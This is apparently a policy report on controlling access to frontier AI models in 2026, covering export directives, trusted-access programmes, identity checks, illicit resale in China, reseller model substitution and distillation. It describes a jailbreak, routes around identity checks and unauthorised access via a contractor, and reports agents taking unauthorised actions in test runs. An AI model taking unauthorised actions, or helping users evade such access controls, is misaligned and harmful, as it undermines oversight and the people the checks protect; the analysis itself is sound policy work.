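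OpenAI makes an exception for selected partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, which may use the models in security work for their own clients (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Only the partner has access to the models, and it passes the results to the client. A hospital without AI specialists can get its systems tested this way. But the results may include a working attack on a flaw in widely used software, and OpenAI has not checked the client who receives it.

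### The June executive order

The companies ran these programmes themselves until June, when the government became involved in choosing users. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for reviewing the most capable models, which Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes in detail. The US electronic intelligence and code-breaking agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), uses classified tests to assess a model's hacking abilities. If the NSA designates the model a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

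The order does not define a trusted partner or say how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. Just Security points out that a model could in theory stay with the government and its chosen partners indefinitely. It is also unclear what happens if the testers need more than 30 days. Trump had rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Since the process is voluntary, a developer could presumably release the model anyway and risk angering the government.

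The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to design the tests. CISA, which helps protect power grids, hospitals and government networks, had lost about a third of its staff under Trump. The order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, but ten days later the department acted on its own authority.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

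On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5, the company's new public model, and Mythos 5, the more powerful version for selected customers. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. That evening Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and published *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

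Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider can usually estimate a customer's location from a network address or payment card, but neither shows citizenship. The provider could therefore mistake a French engineer in Boston for an American, or an American student in Paris for a French citizen. An American driving licence doesn't prove citizenship either, because foreign residents can hold one.

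Anthropic could have asked users for passports, but it said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Checking 200 million users at a million passports a day would have taken more than six months. The directive did not include a grace period, which might have let Anthropic keep the model running for a smaller group of verified Americans while it checked other users.

The government acted because it had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Anthropic, officials described the evidence only verbally, and the jailbreak mainly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed exposed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

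Organisations regained access first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic allowing it to restore Mythos 5 for a selected group, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

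Anthropic's promises around the time of the reversal included letting federal officials test its most capable models before release and working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. None of the promises that Bove lists involves checking users' nationality, which Anthropic no longer needed to do once the controls ended. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other companies to consider whether they needed such checks.

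Later in the year, companies added identity checks, such as OpenAI's hardware keys and the tiers of Anthropic's relaunched programme, but only for security professionals who wanted extra abilities. Unless Anthropic has built a nationality check for ordinary customers without announcing it, a second order like the first would probably lead to another complete shutdown.

### The security case

The government was seriously worried that a good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would let attackers use Mythos 5's hacking abilities to shut down hospitals or freeze payment networks. Anthropic itself had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had built strong enough safeguards against this kind of misuse. If officials believed that a working jailbreak was already circulating, they would have expected each day of consultation to give attackers more time.

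Nationality was still a poor way to identify dangerous users. An American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, while the ban shut out British hospitals and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted. The department probably used nationality because export law, which it already had available, deals with foreign access.

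Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the jailbreak as minor, and its account makes the directive look like an overreaction. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have mostly had to rely on the company's version. Anthropic also objected that no provider can prevent every jailbreak, and that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model. It tried instead to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, kept customers' data for 30 days and shut down the attacks it found.

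*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who suggested that Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself, since a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that agrees. The article also quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it absurd to keep the best models from Britain while favouring the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

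### Voluntary review or licensing

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. The 12-day delay would be well worth it if the review found a dangerous flaw, but the public does not know whether it found anything.

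Although the order disclaims any licensing requirement, the Center for American Progress argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public gets it. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, reaches a similar conclusion in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*. Londoño dislikes formal pre-approval of the kind medicines go through, but thinks the present arrangement may be worse, because a formal system would at least require published reasons and a way to appeal.

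The two June cases are different. The directive to Anthropic was a licence requirement under the functional definition in American administrative law, because Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to serve foreign customers. The Next Web, in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, also describes the department as dropping a "licence requirement". OpenAI received a request that it could lawfully have refused, so "voluntary" describes its legal position accurately. The word is misleading about its practical position, because refusing would have been risky two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline.

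The civil-liberties objections are mainly about how officials could use this power. People use AI models to write and to find information, so a government that can hold back a model might demand changes to its output on politics. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, just before an election, counts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard for outsiders to notice while the framework remains unpublished.

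Critics also suspect the government of retaliating against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after it sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Brennan Center notes that the export directive raised the question of whether the two actions were connected, and that the administration's allies denied that they were. The timing gives the critics some support, because the Commerce Department acted before the testing process in the June order could have existed. But the restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that Anthropic was not the only target, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos.

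Most of the parties accept that the government should have some power. Anthropic said in its statement that officials should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set by law. Just Security reports that OpenAI planned to push for mandatory evaluations. Just Security also suggests that large companies may like the current arrangement because they can help write the rules and join the list of partners while smaller competitors wait to be admitted.

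### Defenders who are shut out

A short access list drawn up quickly can easily leave out an important defender. According to Tech Brew, Axios reported in April that CISA, one of the main agencies for defending American infrastructure, had no access to Mythos Preview, although the NSA was already using it. CISA had to wait while private companies used the model to search for flaws. Anthropic's reasons for not including CISA at first are not public.

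Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many other defenders have had access to the leading models but found that they refused too many requests. Anthropic acknowledged similar complaints about Fable 5. When the model came back in July, it switched to weaker models more often than before, according to Londoño. Customers who had done nothing wrong got a somewhat less useful product.

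The application process excludes people too. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. A refugee whose passport has expired may have no document that the check accepts, and security researchers who publish under a pseudonym may not want to give their legal name. The cost of the paid plan and the hardware key matters little to a bank but may put off a student or a volunteer. OpenAI also does not accept two models of key made by TrustKey.

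Mistakes are difficult to correct. If an account remains ineligible after the identity check, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. An explanation would help fraudsters, but without one an honest applicant cannot find out what went wrong. OpenAI once removed Blue access from a group of individuals because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

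Wrongful refusals may far outnumber correct ones, even if the check is quite accurate. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 20 are criminals. The check stops 15 of the criminals and wrongly refuses 3% of the honest applicants, which is about 300 people, or 20 for every criminal stopped. That could still be worthwhile if a single criminal might shut down a hospital. An appeal to a human reviewer would probably get many of the 300 approved, and the company could have the reviewer look hardest at applicants who want the most dangerous abilities.

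A wrongly refused customer usually has no due process claim against a private company. That might change if officials help choose who gets access, as the June order envisages. Even then, an organisation left off the list would need to show that it was entitled to the model.

Funding helps some of those who are excluded. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and providers of essential services with few resources, and Anthropic has a $35 million fund for groups that help secure free software. Neither helps people who fail the identity check.

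### An AI driver's licence

Trusted access applies to a few dangerous abilities. A broader proposal would require everyone who uses an advanced AI system to hold an "AI driver's licence". Applicants would show identification, take an online course on safe and ethical use, and pass an exam. The whole process would take five to twelve hours. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit them. Providers would have to check that each customer had a licence. It would be cheap, normally permanent, and would not require a background check.

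Supporters of licensing users argue that most AI regulation deals with developers and neglects users. People would learn about the risks through getting a licence, and the resulting register could help investigators after an attack. Unlike a closed register, it would stay open to newcomers, so nobody would be disadvantaged by starting late.

An important weakness of the comparison with driving is that driving tests reduce accidents by people who want to drive safely, while somebody planning a cyberattack can pass an ethics exam as easily as anyone else. Without a background check, even people convicted of hacking could get a licence. The register might deter some of these people, but a trusted access programme already records its members' identities and can check only those who want access to dangerous capabilities.

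Training is more relevant to accidents. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, sometimes do things their users have not authorised, and a trained user might confine them to a test system first. But developers may be able to reduce this problem more easily. In OpenAI's tests without its usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber took unauthorised actions in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, an improvement that required nothing of users.

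Licensing would take a lot of time because so many people use AI. If 100 million people each spent five hours getting a licence, it would take 500 million hours in total, or about 250,000 years of full-time work. Some people would turn to foreign providers or unlicensed models, as the proposal's supporters acknowledge. Opponents add that a committee might fill the exam with its own political preferences, that established companies could use the rules to keep out competitors, and that an international body would give China and Russia a say in what software people elsewhere may use.

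The proposed scope is also a problem, because the licence would cover systems in the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act, which depends largely on what a system is for. A manager using a program to screen job applicants would need a licence, but a hacker using a general-purpose model to break into a bank might not.

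## Illicit access to hosted AI models

Someone who fails an identity check, or never takes one, may still reach a hosted model through another person's access. An employee or contractor can share their work access. A thief can steal a customer's password or API key, and a fraudster can open accounts in false names. A customer can also resell a valid account. Resellers often combine these routes, for example by opening accounts in false names and paying for them with stolen cards.

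False and resold accounts are mostly ordinary ones, so their users get the public model with its normal safeguards. Very few accounts can reach a restricted model, so an outsider usually needs help from someone with such an account, or a key stolen from an approved organisation. Stolen keys are hard to count because the provider's logs record the thief's requests under the customer's name. A customer who pays by use may notice an unusual bill before the provider detects the theft.

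### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online forum began using it without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, citing an unnamed source and documents its reporters had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says the reporters also saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

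The group used the chat service Discord to share information about unreleased AI models, and one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the group got in partly through this person and partly by working out where Anthropic hosted the model, using information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* emphasizes the guess about the model's address, while The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used the contractor's credentials. If the credentials were essential, this was diversion, like the hired hand selling rat poison from the registered farmer's stock. The contractor's systems lacked a basic check if the address alone was enough to get in.

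Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The company does not appear to have published findings since, so it is unclear how many people used Mythos Preview, when they lost access, or whether Anthropic knew about them before Bloomberg did.

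Whether Anthropic knew matters because logging is one of the main advantages of hosted access. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, so a filter for cyberattacks would have had little to detect. Comparing the requests with the contractor's assigned work might have worked better. The known harm was small, but only because of what these users chose to do.

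### The resale market for Claude in China

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies that are more than half owned by firms based there. Many people in China use Claude anyway. Zilan Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes an open trade in access through "transfer stations", servers abroad that pass customers' requests to Anthropic and send back the answers.

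Merchants at the top of the supply chain collect accounts in bulk, and others supply the phone numbers, payment cards and identity documents needed to open them. The transfer station spreads its customers' requests across a pool of these accounts and takes payment in yuan. Its customers include programmers, companies, students, professors and smaller resellers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain. If Anthropic bans one station's accounts, the merchants and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

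Stations commonly charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for use that Anthropic sells for a dollar, and some charge a tenth of the official price or less. Illicit goods often cost more than legal ones, but these sellers have several ways to keep prices low. Some exploit free credits, discounts and flat-rate subscriptions meant for one person, and some use stolen cards. Others secretly substitute a cheaper model. Sellers may also sell records of their customers' conversations, which developers can use to train other models. Several Chinese developers said publicly that selling these records is the main source of profit, but Qian could not verify how common the practice is.

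Qian argues that every check American companies added created a market in evading it. Phone checks, for example, brought business to suppliers of foreign phone numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for an identity document and a live selfie. Sellers can try to defeat this check with forgeries or by paying people in poorer countries to take it for them. In a similar earlier trade, iris scans for the digital identity project Worldcoin sold for under $30 each. People who sell their faces or documents this way run a serious risk, because a buyer can reuse them for bank fraud.

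Qian's evidence comes from public discussions, informal conversations and desk research. It shows convincingly that the trade exists and adapts, but it does not show how many more people would use Claude in China without the checks. The identity check has also been only partly tested. Qian reaches Claude from mainland China through a connection that appears to come from Singapore, and Anthropic has never asked her for a document. According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman replied that the company keeps changing its detection systems and has worked to disrupt the networks behind the resale trade.

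### What the buyers get

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for unofficial services in the code that researchers publish with their papers. It began with 92 projects that used language models through an API, drawn from two 2024 conferences, and found that 21 used at least one unofficial service. The addresses in that code led to 17 services and 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review. Many customers are therefore academics, mostly at institutions in places where the official services are restricted, such as China.

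The researchers audited three of the 17 services between September and December 2025. (Qian's essay mistakenly says they audited all 17.) They tested eight models on each service and asked the official versions the same questions. They also used fingerprinting, which identifies a model by comparing its answers to selected questions with those of known models.

In 11 of the 24 cases, the fingerprint pointed to a different model from the one advertised. For example, a model that one service advertised as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The method was right 96% of the time when the researchers tested it on models whose identity they knew, so errors are unlikely to account for all 11 mismatches.

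The largest gap was on questions from American medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8% correctly through the official API but about 37% through the three unofficial services. The fingerprints matched Gemini-2.5-flash at all three, although Qian cites the gap as evidence of model swapping. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the right model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money.

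At two services, the model offered as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small could hardly have scored that well, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the services sent different questions to different models.

A reseller's costs explain why buyers often get a different model from the one they paid for. Suppose a job costs $10 at the official price and the reseller charges $2. The reseller would lose $8 by buying access to the real model at that price. To profit, it must get access for less than $2 or substitute another model, and a small open-weight model might do the job for a few cents. The buyer sees only a model's name and a plausible answer. On a difficult science test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 45%. The gap became obvious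 only on the hard mathematics test, where they scored 3% and 14%.

A cheated buyer is also unlikely to get a refund. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. The services form what economists call a market for lemons, where buyers cannot recognise an honest seller and so will not pay extra for one, which makes it hard for honest sellers to compete.

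*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Answers differed noticeably from the official ones at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged that price or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The results do not show that paying more reliably gets better answers, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

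Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. Providers measure and bill use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and at least one service charged for the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues chose services with English websites that took cards or PayPal, so their results may not apply to Chinese transfer stations.

For a licensing authority, this means that fewer people get Claude from resellers than pay for it. This gives some protection against careless criminals, but careful ones can compare a reseller's answers with the official model's before relying on them.

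### Fraudulent accounts and distillation

Chinese AI laboratories are among the largest illicit users, if Anthropic is right. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. The laboratories allegedly wanted the answers to train their own models. Anthropic attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek.

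Anthropic made further accusations in June and September.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Laboratory | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | As above |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | As above |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | About 25,000 |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 |

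The June figures come from a letter to two US senators, described in Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. They work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might need. An account like that does not stand out, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across many accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

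Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered activity up to August. WDEZ reports that the document named seven laboratories in China and called Alibaba's operation the largest. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) says that operation involved 151 million exchanges, and that the laboratories also used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys.

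According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude, nearly 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as its own. The customers didn't know they were using Claude, and their questions, some apparently about Chinese police and military work, ended up on an American company's servers. The report also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors. A company that only buys transcripts needs no account, so identity checks would not stop it.

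The laboratories do not appear to have answered the February figures in detail, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind them. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it used its account to argue for chip export controls it already supported. A joint report by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, which Caixin Global (2026) described in September, gave Anthropic's account some support. The agencies accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, a weaker claim than the allegation in Anthropic's June letter that the government was complicit.

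Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House are wrong to see the resale trade as built for laboratories that distil American models, though she does not dispute that the distillation happens. Anthropic gives her some support by describing a single resale network, with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If those accounts are among the 24,000, most of the 24,000 belonged to a reseller that also served ordinary buyers. In that case, the number of exchanges is a better measure of what the laboratories did than the number of accounts, provided Anthropic separated the two kinds of traffic correctly.

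Other doubts are about fairness. Lichtenberg (2026) places the February accusations in a long debate about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate technique when companies apply it to their own models. Anthropic has also trained its models on other people's work, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This history weakens its moral complaint but does not affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

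### What a provider can still do

A provider that cannot keep out every illicit user can still make illicit use more expensive. If an account costs *a* to open and lasts for *n* exchanges before the provider closes it, evading the checks adds *a/n* to the cost of each exchange.

Alibaba's accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. Suppose getting each account through an identity check cost $30, roughly the top price for a Worldcoin scan. That would add 2.6 cents to each exchange, or $750,000 for all 25,000 accounts, which a company of Alibaba's size could easily afford. If Anthropic had closed each account after 100 exchanges, Alibaba would have needed 288,000 accounts, at a cost of $8.6 million. A stricter check that raised the price of an account to $300, without faster closures, would have cost Alibaba nearly as much. The two measures together would have cost it about $86 million, so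 faster detection and better identity checks are worth much more together than separately.

Limiting each account's request rate is less promising. A limit low enough to hinder accounts that average 26 exchanges a day would also hinder many honest programmers. Higher charges could help against resellers. Ending free credits and flat-rate subscriptions would remove some of resellers' cheapest sources of access, though ordinary customers would lose these offers too. A laboratory that pays full price is harder to deter this way, and the provider earns money from the laboratory's account until the provider closes it.

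Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. If this works, it would help even when Anthropic fails to notice a fraudulent account.

The last resort is to cut off access. Anthropic can close one account, a whole network or a vendor's connection, or switch a model off for everyone, as it did in June. It can end a thief's access without knowing their name or country. Nobody can remotely cut off access to smuggled opium or to a diverted machine gun, which keeps working until the police find it.

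Closing an account does not recover the answers the model has already given. A hacker who loses access still has the attack code the model wrote, and a laboratory still has its training data and any model it has distilled. The user can also come back under another name, just as a Taiwanese smoker whose smuggler was arrested could look for another. Resellers make this easier by hiding their customers from the provider. When Anthropic bans a reseller's account, it may cut off dozens of people without learning who they are.

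### Reducing illicit use or moving it

Suppose 1,000 people use a model illicitly and a new identity check leads the provider to close 600 of their accounts. Of those 600 people, 400 return through a reseller, 100 switch to another company's model and 100 give up. If the provider does not recognise the 400 who returned, it can truthfully announce that it closed 600 accounts and sees 600 fewer illicit users. It actually has 200 fewer, and there are only 100 fewer across all companies.

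The 2026 figures on whether identity checks reduce illicit use are discouraging but inconclusive. Anthropic said in February that it had tightened verification for the kinds of account that fraudsters most often exploited, and it began asking for selfies in April. The checks did not stop large laboratories. Alibaba's campaign started on 22 April, and Moonshot's recorded exchanges rose from 3.4 million in Anthropic's February report to 23 million in its September report. But some of that rise may reflect better detection, and because demand for Claude was growing, illicit use might have risen even faster without the checks.

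Resale prices would be better evidence, because checks that make accounts scarce should also make them more expensive. Researchers would also have to test the quality of the access they bought, since a reseller facing higher costs may keep its price and switch to a cheaper model. A lasting rise in the price of genuine access would suggest that the checks were working. Prices of a tenth of the official rate suggest that accounts were still plentiful in the spring of 2026.

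Test purchases could also show how much illicit use a provider misses. Researchers could buy access from 100 resellers and send each a harmless, distinctive request that the provider can find in its logs. If the provider had already flagged 40 of the accounts used, it would be catching about 40% of such accounts, and 24,000 flagged accounts would imply about 60,000 in total. Like other capture-recapture estimates, this one would probably be too low, because resellers that are easy for researchers to find are probably easy for the provider to find too. Repeating the purchases every few months would still show whether the total was rising or falling, as long as that bias stayed about the same.

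A provider could learn most about a check's effect by introducing it in some countries several months before others. Assigning it at random to individual accounts would work less well, because anyone who failed could open another account and hope to avoid the check. If fraudulent accounts fell by 5,000 in the countries with the check and rose by 5,000 elsewhere, resellers would merely have moved. If the rise elsewhere were smaller, the provider would need test purchases in both groups of countries, and ideally figures from its competitors, to tell whether some people had stopped.

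## People and developers beyond the licensing state's reach

A licensing authority has to find people, inspect what they hold and punish those who break the rules, and it can usually do these things only inside its own borders. Anthropic can close the accounts of the resellers who serve China, but American police cannot arrest them there. In the invented country, the agriculture ministry cannot count the rat poison across the river. Foreign supply can also weaken a licence among the people it covers. If the cooperative across the river began selling to farmers on the ministry's side, those farmers would have less reason to register for domestic poison.

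### Opium smokers beside China

British colonial officials argued about this in the 1920s. In 1923 the League of Nations' opium committee concluded that existing measures in Asian colonies had achieved about as much as they could. It recommended that governments take over all opium sales, pay shop staff a fixed salary and cap sales according to the number of adult Chinese men in each territory. It also wanted governments to explore registering and rationing smokers, as some territories already did. The British minister for the colonies suggested that Britain would meet its treaty obligations if Hong Kong registered its confirmed smokers and banned opium for everyone else.

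A Hong Kong committee under Claud Severn, a senior official, rejected the idea of licensing opium smokers in 1924. It expected smokers without a licence to buy opium from China. Ten to twelve thousand people travelled between the colony and China every day, and smugglers could use about 400 miles of coast and land border. The committee compared the task to banning something from Manchester while the rest of England used it freely. It also expected people to trade licences or use them under false names, and syndicates to put forward poor residents as licence holders.

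Officials were not even sure how many people lived in Hong Kong. The census figure was about 680,000. A contractor who collected the colony's human waste had used that figure to predict 1,100 piculs a day (a picul is about 60 kilograms), but he was collecting about 2,500. The committee worked out from this that the true population was over 1.3 million.

The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, already registered smokers, but the committee thought the colony a poor comparison because it was a long sea voyage from China and its Chinese residents were a small minority. Taiwan was an in-between case. It was also an island, but its population was mostly Chinese and it lay only about 130 kilometres from the mainland at the nearest point.

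Taiwan's experience supports the committee's view on smuggling. Dealers there sold about as much opium illegally in 1929 as the government sold legally, and the committee had estimated the same ratio for Hong Kong, which had no register. If both estimates are right, Taiwan's illegal share was no lower than Hong Kong's, despite Taiwan's register and sea border.

The committee's figures for total consumption, however, imply about 20 grams of opium a year for each resident of Hong Kong, using the larger population figure, while Taiwan's for 1929 imply about 14. The comparison is rough, partly because Hong Kong had more than its share of adult men, who did most of the smoking. But smoking in Taiwan had also fallen a long way since 1900, so the committee was probably too quick to conclude that a register beside China would achieve nothing. Hong Kong's government also earned money from selling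 opium, which gave officials a reason to prefer the existing system.

A committee in Malaya was more hopeful. It reported in 1924 that only control over individual smokers could eventually end the habit. Officials there had cut supplies to opium shops by 10% in 1920, but this led to hoarding, profiteering and disorder, and they gave up after a few months. The committee thought an early register would also fail, because many Chinese residents distrusted registration and could buy smuggled opium instead. It proposed to start with government shops, each with an observer to study the customers, then introduce a simple register and, only after a long trial, rations. London accepted the plan, and by 1926 the Federated Malay States had replaced all their private opium shops with government ones.

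The League's investigators later toured the region and agreed with part of Hong Kong's case. They warned that smugglers driven out of one territory would reappear in another, and they asked governments to coordinate their patrols and impose equally severe penalties. At a conference in Bangkok in 1931, governments agreed to sell opium only through state shops unless they licensed and rationed smokers, which left registration optional.

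Controlling exports at the source worked in one case. For years smugglers had shipped opium to Hong Kong from England, where nobody controlled its export. In 1916 the shipping company Alfred Holt, whose vessels the smugglers kept using, asked the British government to change the law. It did, and the Hong Kong committee reported that no more opium came from England. Opium from Persia and China kept arriving, because London had no power over the producers there.

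### A closed licence among states

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 applies a closed licence to countries. Under its 1967 cut-off date, five countries count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to pursue disarmament.

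India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could join only as states without nuclear weapons, so they would have to disarm first, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could restrict what they sold to India even though India had not signed it. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 the group refused most nuclear exports to countries other than the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty, unless they accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India kept its weapons, but by 2008 a uranium shortage was forcing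 its power reactors to run well below capacity.

Supplier controls do not bind outsiders who become suppliers themselves. In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied uranium centrifuge designs from a European company, much as a thief might copy a model's weights. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Sanctions depended on what else governments wanted. The United States imposed them on India and Pakistan after both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and lifted most of them in September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The United Nations has sanctioned North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006, but the country had tested five more bombs by 2017.

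In September 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against nuclear exports to countries that don't open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors and repeated its promise not to test, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters said inspectors would see more than before. Critics said the group had rewarded a country for staying out, while countries that had given up weapons got nothing extra. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and China went ahead with two more reactors there despite objections from other suppliers. No member left the treaty in protest, so the exemption seems to have damaged the suppliers' rule more than the treaty.

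The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, even though some countries are outside it. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, and today nine do. Alliances and the difficulty of making bomb material also helped keep the number down.

### Allied access to American models

In June, the Commerce Department cut foreign users off from the American AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They got nothing in return, whereas most countries accepted the nuclear treaty in exchange for something. Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. When officials partly relaxed it two weeks later, they let foreign employees of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).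 Companies that were not approved still needed one. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use the model without a licence, while her counterpart at a French bank could not.

Foreign defenders started asking for access in April, within days of the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned to admit British banks within a week (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)). Indian payment companies, including Razorpay and Pine Labs, wanted access to look for flaws in their own systems (Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026)).

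Diplomacy seems to have helped some organisations outside the US get access. Three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*, which reported this, also said that Anthropic had refused EU regulators. Schaefer (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences against the model. It is unclear how much of this was Anthropic's choice, because the trade site TeckNexus reported in *Anthropic Mythos Model* that the European Commission would need American permission.

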